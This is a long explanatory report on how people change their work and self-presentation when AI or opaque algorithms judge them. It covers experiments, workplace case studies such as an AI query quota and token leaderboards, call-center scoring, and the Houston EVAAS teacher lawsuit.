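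In one experiment in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) separated the effect of being assessed from the effect of the assessor being an AI. They asked people to rate how analytically they approach tasks, from 1 to 7. People who were told nothing about an assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. Expecting a human assessor therefore raised the average by 0.18 points, and expecting an AI instead raised it by another 0.25. These are self-descriptions, which can change while people's work stays the same.

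### Captions for ChatGPT or a graduate student

The economists David Almog, Lucas Lippman and Daniel Martin looked at the work itself in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. In November 2024 they recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They earned $8 for taking part, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture.

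The researchers told 105 people that ChatGPT would rank their captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Everyone saw the same three criteria: captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption, regardless of which judge its author expected.

| Average per caption | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a graduate student |
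|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Time in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Share with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Grade from the graduate students, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time. The graduate students and ChatGPT, who both graded the captions, disagreed about whether the results were worse. Length explains part of the disagreement, since an extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the students' grades and half a point to ChatGPT's. The 22 extra characters should therefore have raised the students' grades by about 0.22 points, but the grades rose by only 0.10. At equal length, captions written for ChatGPT scored lower by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation, depending on the grader and the prompt.

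Comparing captions with length held constant can mislead an employer, because people chose the length in response to the judge, so the comparison leaves out part of their response. A company buys whole captions, and the human graders slightly preferred the ones written for ChatGPT. The safest interpretation is that people wrote more and took less care over each line.

The difference in speed came from pasting. Typed captions took nearly three times as long as pasted ones, and the two groups took about the same time once the researchers allowed for pasting. The researchers used pasting as their main sign that someone had used an outside tool such as a chatbot. It was 9.7 percentage points more common under the AI judge, but this result depends on fairly few people. The gap is about 200 captions. Ten people could produce it by pasting all 20 of theirs, and 26 participants pasted in at least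 18 rounds. Pasting does not explain the AI-judged group's lower quality at equal length, because the human graders gave pasted captions higher marks.

People were also reluctant to admit using a chatbot. Asked directly, 13 of the 208 said they had used one. When the researchers offered $1 for correctly predicting whether AI-detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 said it would.

People may have pasted less when they expected a human judge because they feared the judge's disapproval. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see that they were using it. They had reason to, because evaluators took more points off for following three additional AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. The caption graders showed no such dislike of AI use, so people in that experiment who avoided pasting may have received lower marks as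 a result.

People may also value a human reader's approval more than an AI's. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how happy a high score from their judge made them. The average was 4.41 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT.

The argument for using the AI judge is that it costs less. ChatGPT graded a caption for less than a third of a cent, while the three graduate students cost about $1.56 per caption, more than twice the 70 cents that the average participant earned for writing one. Hiring one grader instead of three would still cost about 50 cents a caption, so AI judging would have to make the captions quite a lot worse before human grading paid for itself.

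### Why the bonus went to the top 30 percent

If every caption with a grade of 7 or more had earned the dollar, people who thought ChatGPT was a generous marker could have decided that a mediocre caption would pass. The lower quality could then have come from their expectation of generous grading, even though it looked like a loss of motivation.

Ranking the captions removes this explanation. If a lenient judge adds a point to every caption, the order stays the same and the top 30 percent still win, so someone who expects leniency has no reason to relax. An earlier pilot used a pass mark instead, and the results were similar.

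People may also have thought that ChatGPT favors long captions, which would explain the extra 22 characters. They may have expected it to rank less predictably than a person, which would make extra effort less worthwhile. In the earlier example of a pass mark, doubling the effect of luck would halve what a point of real improvement adds to a borderline person's chance of passing. The experiment therefore shows that the judge's identity changed the work, but not how much of the change came from people caring less and how much from their guessing what ChatGPT would reward.

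### Sounding analytical for the machine

Goergen and colleagues ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants on how people present themselves to an AI assessor. Most people think of AI as good at logic and bad at feelings, so the researchers predicted that people would expect an AI assessor to reward analytical qualities and would emphasize those qualities in themselves.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than did those who expected a person. The same pattern appeared among 278 freelancers who applied for a real event-planning job on Upwork, though the researchers could not fully randomize who saw which advertisement.

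In another study, participants competed for a place in a paid research pool by ranking eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if all four come last. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person to, a modest difference equivalent to moving one analytical quality up two places.

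Modest shifts can still change who gets chosen. Goergen and colleagues simulated an employer who selects everyone above 6 on the seven-point analytical scale, and 27 percent of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment. The figure depends partly on the cut-off, though other cut-offs produced similar patterns. Among people who went through both kinds of assessment, the average was 6.00 under AI and 5.52 under a human, which put many of them close to the cut-off. Some would also have crossed it by chance when they answered the same questions a second time.

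To test whether the belief about AI was the cause, the researchers tried to change it. Before the ranking task, one group wrote down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as for people with a human assessor, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In a second experiment, participants wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor (21 against 20).

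This is good evidence that the belief matters, but many people quit when they reached the writing exercise. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of that group, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to reconsider.

Telling participants that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision helped less. Their median was 19, halfway between AI alone (18) and a human alone (20). Employers that add human review should therefore expect staff to keep some of the habits they adopt for the AI.

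People can also adapt to AI assessment when no AI is used. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a hiring company's game-based tests. The company had not said who did the assessing, but applicants mostly suspected an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected it, the more they said they had adjusted their behavior, though the correlation was weak (0.12). According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works, the company's software does not use AI. The school advises organizations to tell candidates which criteria an AI applies.

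### The same feedback under two names

Telling people that a machine judged their work can have a downside even when the machine judges well. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this at a financial company whose staff phone people with overdue loans. For a month, 265 recently hired employees received daily emails that pointed out mistakes in their calls and suggested better wording. AI wrote the emails for about half of them, and experienced managers wrote the rest. The researchers separately chose at random whether each employee's emails named the AI system or a manager as the author, so about half of the employees were misinformed about who wrote them.

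The table gives the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

| | Email named AI as its author | Email named a manager as its author |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who received AI feedback collected 12.9 percent more than those who received feedback from managers. The AI's emails identified about 24 mistakes each and the managers' about 11, although both reviewed five calls per employee per day. But employees who believed the feedback came from AI collected 5.4 percent less than those who believed it came from a manager. This drop was largely a reaction to the stated source, since the emails were equally good whichever name was on them. Among employees who received AI feedback, those who knew its source corrected about 14 mistakes over the month, while those who thought a manager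 had written it corrected about 18.

In a survey afterwards, employees who believed an AI was advising them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues attribute this to psychological bias, because the company planned to use the system for training. But they also cite a report that a quarter of call-center operators were considering replacing their agents with AI, so the worry was reasonable.

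An honest employer would have to tell employees whether their feedback came from AI or from managers. In this experiment, employees told it came from AI still performed 6.9 percent better than those told it came from managers. Disclosure hurt performance only among employees in roughly their first three months, and Tong and colleagues suggest using managers for novices and AI for experienced staff. However, hardly anyone in the experiment had been there longer than seven months, so it provides no evidence about employees with ten years in the job.

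The feedback was also only advice. Human resources kept control of promotions and dismissals, and the managers' only task was to help people improve. Employees might willingly follow an AI's suggestions but resent the same system if it set their pay.

### Lower pay from an AI manager

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft, where 382 players tried three times to make an iron pickaxe in ten minutes. After each attempt, a manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Depending on the group, the manager was a skilled human player, one of two AI systems, or a human who received an AI's advice.

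The human managers rated 46 percent of attempts as advanced, while each AI gave that rating to 1 percent. Average pay per attempt was 29 cents under human managers and 26 cents under humans with AI advice. It was 18 cents under an AI that applied rules about how quickly a player progressed, and 11 cents under an AI trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos.

Under human managers, players who got a lower rating than they had given themselves considered it unfair. Under the rule-based AI, their sense of fairness depended much less on the rating, and on average they found its evaluations as fair as the human managers', though they earned 40 percent less under it. Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating less personally when nobody seems to intend it, and they warn that employers could exploit this. When a human delivered the AI-advised ratings, players again reacted to how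 those ratings compared with the ones they had given themselves.

The evidence that motivation survived the pay cut is weaker than the title suggests. The harsher AI, which cut pay by 60 percent, lowered both fairness and motivation. The estimated loss of motivation under the rule-based AI was half as large and could be due to chance, but the data could not rule out a loss as large as the harsher AI's. Unlike the debt-collection study, the experiment does not isolate the effect of being judged by a machine, because the AIs also gave different ratings from the human managers.

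People do not always find a machine's judgment easier to take than a person's. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) cites research in which people being screened for mental health problems found chatbots more judgmental than human professionals, even though the conversations contained the same information. People can probably dismiss a low mark for making a pickaxe much more easily than a machine's questions about their state of mind.

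### A robot as the next in line

People who lose a human judge may partly be losing an audience. *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023) reports that people produce less when they work alongside algorithms than when they work with other people, especially when the team shares its pay. In the experiment, described in their 2019 working paper *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, three workers took turns coloring in a grid for 12 seconds each and passed it down the line. In 12 of the 20 sessions, a robot set to perform like an average person took one of the three places.

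People in lines with a robot earned about 8 cents less for the team or themselves in each five-minute period, a small loss of around 2 percent of the roughly $3.70 a perfect worker could produce. Comparing people in the middle position, who passed their work to either a person or a robot, is more informative. They produced more if a person came next when the team shared its pay, but it made no difference when each worker's pay depended only on their own output.

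People seem to work harder when someone whose income depends on them can see their work. The robot in this study was a colleague and did not judge anyone, so the result applies only indirectly to AI appraisal. But it suggests that a supervisor who reads the work and is affected by its quality puts a kind of pressure on staff that a scoring system does not.

### From an hour online to a career

These experiments are short. The caption task took an average of 75 minutes, the Minecraft sessions took about 40, and the debt collectors took part for only a month. The gains in hand washing under electronic monitoring took about three years to fade to their first-month level, so an effect measured in an hour may be a reaction to novelty.

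The tasks are also simple. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and work, found that over 70 percent of experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. Tong and colleagues say their result applies to structured work with a clear goal and known good and bad scripts. A caption writer or a debt collector can improve by following advice about what to write or say next, but a doctor deciding whether to order another scan cannot. A machine's verdict on that decision would also be harder to accept and to check.

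Most participants had little at stake. Someone who writes captions for strangers at a dollar each has no reputation with the judge and no colleagues to let down. Professionals have both, and they take pride in their work. All three could protect quality under an AI judge better than the caption experiment suggests. But professionals also have more to lose from a low score, so they have more reason to game it. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

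Beliefs about AI may also change. The caption study used GPT-4o as the judge, and many of the participants were probably less used to AI than people are now. Familiarity has not obviously weakened the machine effect so far. Goergen and colleagues measured how much 1,166 Americans knew about AI, how they felt about it and how often they used it. None of these detectably changed how far people shifted toward analytical traits. Only age did, and people younger than about 62 shifted more.

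But the people in that comparison had to guess what an assessor wanted. Employees who get an AI rating every month can compare their ratings with their work and with their colleagues' ratings. After a year, they may know that the system rewards long reports or a particular closing phrase, whatever they first believed about machines and logic. They could then stop trying to sound analytical and become better at gaming the system.

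## Workplaces that score by machine: usage logs, surveys and interviews

Employers seldom let outsiders study their records of how staff respond to months or years of scoring. One Chinese medical-device company let Gong and colleagues analyze the text and time of every question its employees asked an internal AI assistant, along with personnel and sales records.

### A quota of 200 questions a month

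The company opened the assistant to its non-production staff on March 1, 2025, to save them time. A salesperson getting ready for a hospital visit could prepare a customer profile and sales pitch with it in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. A month later, only 14.8 percent of employees had tried it, so the chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 people to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target once got a formal warning, and people who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

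The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46 percent by the end of April and 59 percent by the end of June. The quota probably caused most of that rise, although it applied to the whole company at once, so there is no comparison group. Four in ten employees had not sent a query after three months, despite the fine.

Employees who did use the assistant mostly met the quota and stopped. Of the months in which an employee used it, 12 percent ended on exactly 200 queries. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries, and each of the last few workdays for 7 or 8 percent.

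Gong and colleagues classed 31 percent of the queries as low quality, meaning that the employee had already sent the identical query that month or that it was personal or off-task. A language model judged whether queries were related to work, and on a sample of 1,000 it agreed closely with the majority view of three human readers (a kappa of 0.82). The count of repeats is conservative because it misses questions that an employee resent with one word changed. But people also ask office software idle questions when there is no quota, so the 31 percent alone does not show how many of the low-quality queries the quota caused.

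### What disappeared when the target fell

In July, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters cut the target to 100 without looking at the queries. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and the branches interpreted the memo differently. Nineteen switched immediately, eight switched between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

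This muddle created a natural experiment. Suppose queries per person fall from 100 to 65 in a branch that has switched, and from 100 to 95 over the same months in a branch that has not. Judging by the second branch, queries in the first would have fallen by 5 anyway, so the lower target accounts for the other 30. Gong and colleagues made this comparison across 42 branches, and the table gives their estimates for each employee.

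| Effect of the lower target | Change per month |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (a fall of 30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 (could be chance) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

About 90 percent of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task, which is much stronger evidence of gaming than the 31 percent. The company had been counting those queries as AI adoption.

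The design assumes that branches that switched early would otherwise have developed like those that switched late or never. A branch that acts on a memo within days may have better managers, but the early and late branches had similar staff and similar earlier AI use, and their trends matched before the switch.

The estimate for useful queries is only partly reassuring, because its margin of error includes a drop of about 12 a month from an earlier average of about 63 in the branches that switched. Employees who had stayed around 200 cut back on both useful and useless queries, while other users sent fewer useless queries and more useful ones.

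The sales result is the most striking and the least certain. It comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and the 95 percent range for the gain runs from roughly 1 to 14 percent. Saved time can hardly explain a gain of 7 percent. Even at three minutes per query, sending 29 fewer saves under an hour and a half a month, less than 1 percent of working time. The quota may have done more harm than the lost time alone would account for, because people rushed to fill it in the last days of the month, when they might otherwise have been selling. Gong and colleagues mention this possibility but cannot test it. The true gain may also be nearer the bottom of the range.

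The study compares a high target with a lower one, so it does not show that having no quota would have been better still. Without some pressure, the company might never have got half its staff to open the program.

### Ranking engineers by AI use

American technology companies have gone through a similar episode with tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and AI companies bill for. Employees call running up a high token count "tokenmaxxing."

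A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Fortune (2026) put the total at over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per employee and far more text than anyone could read. The dashboard came down after the press reported on it. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, still defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. This is weak evidence that heavy use would help other employees as much, since the engineer was presumably outstanding already.

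Amazon's unofficial leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, some employees set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon dropped the leaderboard in May 2026, saying it had achieved its aim of encouraging AI use, but employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee was not using AI enough. Amazon also said the leaderboard had never been a formal or approved tool, but an engineer whose manager is asking about AI use still has good reason to care about the ranking.

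In October, Amazon published a memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026), a vice president at the company. The memo calls token counts, tool adoption and numbers of code changes "deeply flawed" measures because they are disconnected from what matters. It warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated. But it also says that they correlate well with the outputs Amazon cares about, and tells engineers that it is appropriate to consider them when thinking about their careers.

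George Baker's distinction between identifying good workers and giving them a good incentive applies here. Teams that use a lot of AI may well deliver more, but an engineer who uses extra tokens to impress a manager may not deliver anything more as a result. The memo distinguishes a measure from a target, but engineers who learn that a number matters for their careers will treat it as a target whatever their employer calls it.

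The memo's advice to managers is better. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that managers should look at the lowest tenth of AI users to find out why the tools are not helping them, and at the highest tenth to check that their output has risen to match. Managers can then use the count to decide where to ask questions. Engineers may also report that AI does not help with their work, which the memo calls "a finding, not a failing." They may be reluctant to do so, because Amazon wants more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week and the memo does not say whether the counts enter formal reviews.

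According to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), the consulting firm told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI, and in February it began collecting data on some senior employees' weekly log-ins. Log-ins are even easier to fake than queries, since logging in takes a few seconds. The Decoder reports that staff in 12 European countries are exempt. Fortune (2026) also names the accounting firm KPMG and the doorbell company Ring among employers that tie AI use to careers or pay.

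Press reports of this kind can establish that gaming happens and how people do it. An employee who admits to cheating is fairly credible because the admission brings no obvious benefit. But reporters hear from people who want to talk, so they cannot say whether 2 percent or 40 percent of Amazon's engineers padded their counts. The researchers in the Chinese study could estimate such a share because they had the queries themselves.

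### Call centers that score every call

British call centers in telecommunications and finance use software to score the work itself through sentiment analysis, an automated reading of how positive or negative a conversation is. In November 2025, Elisa Pannini and Chiara Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers and also interviewed union representatives from eight call centers. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3 percent of agents face constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis.

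Employers introduced the software to make appraisal more consistent. Scoring every call also makes it easier to spot recurring problems and training needs. Some workers reported that their scores dropped after the software arrived and that nobody could tell them why. Managers and software developers usually reassured staff that only the technical content of a call counted. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that the software also judged tone, and that it could penalize employees with accents and neurodivergent employees, such as people with autism.

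An interview cannot establish whether the software penalizes accents. A representative who knows three colleagues with strong accents and falling scores has noticed something worth checking, but only a comparison with human scores of the same calls would show a penalty, and the employer and its supplier have the recordings. The suspicion is reasonable, given how badly some models score real calls. Even a mistaken suspicion matters, because an agent who believes the software marks down her accent may flatten her voice all day or stop trying to raise a score she thinks is fixed.

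Union representatives said that sentiment scores could change variable pay, the part of a salary that depends on performance, by up to 40 percent. For an agent who earns a tenth of her income this way, the largest change would be 4 percent of her income, or about two weeks' pay over a year. The 40 percent figure is a reported maximum and gives little indication of the usual change.

In some of the call centers, an agent could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, but in others this was hard to arrange. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct its mistakes. The right to challenge a score may not be the cause, because there were only eight workplaces and an employer that grants this right is probably considerate in other ways too. But the finding fits the earlier experiment with fundraising staff, in which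 employees who felt well treated responded differently to reduced checking.

### Warehouses and delivery apps

Warehouse workers and couriers are not professionals in the usual sense, but they have been scored automatically for longer than most office workers. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon's warehouses, followed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. Amazon calculates each worker's speed using handheld devices and barcodes on products and workers' badges.

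The labor the system recorded often differed from the labor people had done, and somebody had to sort out the difference. Workers had also developed what they call "tricks" for dealing with the system. Cheon and Erickson compare these to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a factory decades ago, where machine operators competed with themselves to beat their quotas. The game made a dull day pass faster and gave the operators some satisfaction, and it also gave the company more output. A trick can therefore be a small act of resistance and still leave the worker committed to the number, which may be why employers tolerate some of them.

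Couriers and drivers who work through an app often have no supervisor. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 such workers in India and 21 other people involved in the business, and drew on one author's past job at a platform company. Software allocated the orders, judged performance and applied penalties, sometimes for delays caused by traffic. Some penalties could wipe out a week's income. Workers nevertheless believed that people behind the app were making these decisions.

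The Minecraft players seemed to take some comfort in knowing that nobody had intended their low ratings, but the Indian workers could not, because they assumed that a person had decided to fine them and they could not reach that person. Most complaints went through a chat service that handled complicated problems badly, such as penalties and blocked accounts, and workers wanted the right to pass a complaint to a human within a fixed time. Sixteen interviews cannot show how many of India's millions of platform workers feel the same way, but they make clear what a complaint procedure would need to offer.

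### How common machine scoring is

The broadest count comes from a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reported in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025). About 90 percent of the American managers said their firm used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan.

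These figures far exceed the number of firms that rate people by AI, because they also count tools that only assign shifts or record working hours. Most managers thought the tools their firms had chosen improved their decisions. But more than a quarter worried that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool got something wrong, and a similar share said they could not easily follow its logic.

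The evidence is weaker on how much AI is used to write or decide performance reviews. In the Headway survey of October 2026, a third of managers had used AI for feedback or reviews. In a 2025 survey by Resume Builder, which sells help with job applications, six in ten American managers used AI in decisions about the people who reported to them, and more than one in five of those managers often let it make the final decision without human input. The two companies asked different questions, both surveyed people who are paid to answer online surveys, and both benefit from publicity, so neither survey is strong evidence.

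Employers that have rules on using AI chatbots for performance reviews tend to allow them for drafting but not for making decisions. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan Chase let employees draft year-end reviews with its in-house chatbot but left them responsible for the result. This distinction is hard to enforce, because a manager who asks a chatbot to turn six bullet points into a review also leaves the emphasis to the chatbot, and a bland draft may reach the employee almost unchanged.

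Self-reports are unreliable on conduct that people would be embarrassed to admit, such as the caption writers' use of chatbots. A manager asked whether a machine decides his staff's raises has a similar reason to distort the answer. People report more reliably on what they can see and have no reason to hide, such as whether their calls are recorded or whether anyone has ever explained their score.

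### Who controls the score

A supervisor who appraises five calls a month decides what counts as good work, listens for it, and can change her mind when the agent objects. Automated scoring divides these powers among several people, and the table shows who holds some of them.

| Workplace | Who sets the measure | What staff can see | How a score or target gets changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese medical-device firm | The chief executive's office | Their own query count, but not the target | Branches complained, and headquarters cut the target |
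| British call centers | The employer, using an outside supplier's software | The score, but not clear criteria | A manager reviews the call in some centers; in others this is hard to get |
| Amazon warehouses | The company | Their own work rate | Someone corrects gaps between recorded and actual work |
| Indian delivery and driving apps | The platform company | Sometimes live earnings, but not how the app allocates work | Mostly through a chat service |

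The employer's headquarters gains most from machine scoring. It can compare every employee in every branch on one scale, instead of depending on what local managers choose to report. School principals used that freedom to rate almost every teacher satisfactory, and headquarters understandably wants to stop this. But the new information is only as good as the measure, and in the Chinese company headquarters had a false picture of AI use until staff complained.

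Line managers lose discretion when software scores their staff. Many managers in Pannini and Benassi's call centers seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, so they could not explain to an agent why her score had fallen. They still have to deliver the bad news and take the blame for it. Reducing managers' discretion can also be a good thing, because it limits those who play favorites.

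Local officials can also keep more power than headquarters intends. The Chinese assistant's screen showed each employee's running total but not the target, and in 15 branches nobody formally told staff that the chief executive's office had halved the target. For at least six months, staff in those branches still faced warnings and fines for missing the old target, and many kept sending about 200 queries. Those who didn't know about the new target couldn't cite it to contest a penalty.

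The timing of consultation matters as much as access. The union representatives said employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt AI, when they could do little to influence how the scores would affect pay or discipline. The Chinese staff were not consulted beforehand either, but the chief executive's office listened to them three months later. Amazon based its new guideline for engineers on observations of its most successful engineers, who are the least likely to have struggled with the tools.

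The people who choose a measure rarely face its consequences. Mark Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth did not make the top 250 on Meta's token leaderboard, and no one suggested that this reflected badly on their work, but an engineer near the bottom of the list had more reason to worry.

### Workers who would rather have the machine

Some people have good reason to prefer a machine, because they have had a biased boss. In one study in Stefan Pethig and Julia Kroenung's *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (2023), unemployed women choosing who would evaluate their chances of finding work picked an algorithm more often when the alternative was a man than when it was a woman. In another, the women's choices seemed to follow from seeing the algorithm as more objective than a male evaluator.

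The preference extends beyond women. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 47 percent of Americans thought AI would do better than people at treating all job applicants the same way, and 15 percent thought it would do worse. Most respondents still opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision. Both studies concern getting a job, where the applicant doesn't know the evaluator. An employee who already knows their supervisor to be fair or unfair might answer differently.

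Electronic records can protect workers as well as expose them. Cheon and Erickson cite research in which women doing gig work felt safer because the platform tracked them. In a call center, recordings can clear an agent falsely accused of rudeness by a customer, or show that a supervisor marked her down for handling calls the same way her colleagues did. To use them like this, she needs access to the recordings and to her colleagues' scores, which employers normally keep to themselves.

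## What the lawsuits revealed and decided

An employee who asks how a computer calculated her score may get no answer, but she can sometimes force one by suing. American court rules let each side demand documents and sworn answers from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Unions that sued over value-added scores used discovery to obtain facts that no study had reported.

Court files have their own weaknesses as evidence. Each side picks its own experts, and a judge deciding whether a case should go to trial has to read the evidence in favor of the side that wants the trial. None of the American teacher cases below reached a full trial. But people answer under oath, and an admission that hurts the side making it is usually believable.

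### A formula that Houston could not check

Houston began rating teachers partly by value-added in the 2011–12 school year. It bought the scores from SAS, the company that ran Tennessee's model, as a product called EVAAS. Student performance made up half of a teacher's rating from 2012 to 2014 and 30 percent in 2014–15. Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014, and others joined later. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described what the files contained in his 2017 opinion for the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*.

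SAS compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the state average for that grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error. A teacher whose index fell below −2 went into the lowest of five categories, and the school board counted her as ineffective. Jesse Rothstein, whom the teachers had hired as an expert, pointed out that there is no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, although they fall in different categories.

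In 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of removing at least 85 percent of its ineffective teachers, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. The share of these teachers who left was 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 percent in the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The economist Julie Berry Cullen and colleagues found that the system made weak teachers more likely to leave, but that the workforce changed too little to have a detectable effect on students' achievement.

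The district maintained that it had not dismissed anyone solely for low scores. Its files included severance deals with dozens of teachers and letters telling four others that the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for lack of student progress. The union's president identified 12 members with permanent contracts whom the district had moved to dismiss over their scores. All 12 resigned, retired or took another post without a dismissal hearing, so no hearing officer examined their scores.

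SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district. The district admitted that it neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to, and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores.

VAMboozled!'s *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS* reports that after months of negotiation SAS let Rothstein view the code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco. He had more access than any teacher could get, and he still could not reproduce the scores. The blog is a partisan source because it belongs to Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher who was the teachers' other expert, but Smith's opinion also records the failure and notes that the district did not rebut Rothstein's testimony on this point. The failure shows that a teacher could not have proved a score wrong, though it does not show that any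 score was wrong.

The district's own list of frequently asked questions was probably its most damaging document. In it, the district explained that SAS could not recalculate a single teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would have to pay for it again, and that the new run might change every other teacher's report.

Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility," which probably exaggerates how far an error would spread. Suppose SAS had recorded scores 0.2 standard deviations too low for one class of 25 students in a grade of 15,000. Correcting the mistake would raise the grade's average by about 0.0003. For a teacher with the standard error of 0.144 from the earlier invented example, the index would move by roughly 0.002, too little to matter to almost anyone. Teachers who taught the same children the next year could see a larger change, because the model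 carries past results forward. The more serious problem is that the district would have knowingly left a wrong score in place because correcting it cost money.

### Drug samples and test scores

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and a job can count as property if the employer has promised to keep the person in it. Houston teachers with permanent contracts could lose their jobs only for good cause, and teachers with fixed-term contracts had the same protection until the term ended.

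Texas already gave teachers facing dismissal a hearing, a representative and the right to cross-examine witnesses. Federal appeals judges had also ruled that a teacher must hear the reasons for her dismissal in enough detail to show any error in them. The union argued that a teacher who cannot check her score cannot show such errors, even in an otherwise good hearing.

Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case in which the agency had dismissed two air traffic controllers because laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. By the time they appealed, the samples no longer existed. The controllers had learned how the laboratory generally worked and could cross-examine its director. The appeals judges still overturned the dismissals, because the tests were the only meaningful evidence and the controllers could not run their own.

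The Houston teachers were in a similar position. They received a general description of EVAAS and a list of the students linked to them, which explained the method but did not let them check the result. Smith thought their case was stronger than the controllers' in one respect, because a urine test detects a physical substance by a method that hardly anyone disputes, while EVAAS was supposed to measure effectiveness by a method that researchers were still arguing about.

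The district replied that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, and said the remedy was to stop the district from using secret scores this way, which would leave the secrets intact. The district also said that nobody needed to reproduce a score "down to the last decimal point." But SAS calculated scores to two decimal places, and a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's category. The district also argued that a hearing officer could give the score as much or as little weight as he liked. Smith found this impossible to believe, given the goal of removing 85 percent of low scorers.

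Smith used "accurate" to mean only that SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data. He separately considered validity, which is whether a correctly calculated score reflects good teaching, and ruled against the teachers on that question.

### The claims that failed

The teachers also claimed that using EVAAS was irrational. The constitutional test is easy to pass, since a policy needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Rothstein had conceded under questioning that there was pretty good evidence that EVAAS scores are correlated with teachers' effects on test-score growth. Smith found this sufficient, writing that governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results."

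He also rejected the claim that the system was too vague. Teachers knew roughly how SAS measured growth and that they could lose their jobs over a low score. He reasoned that a clear rule can still be unfair or prone to error.

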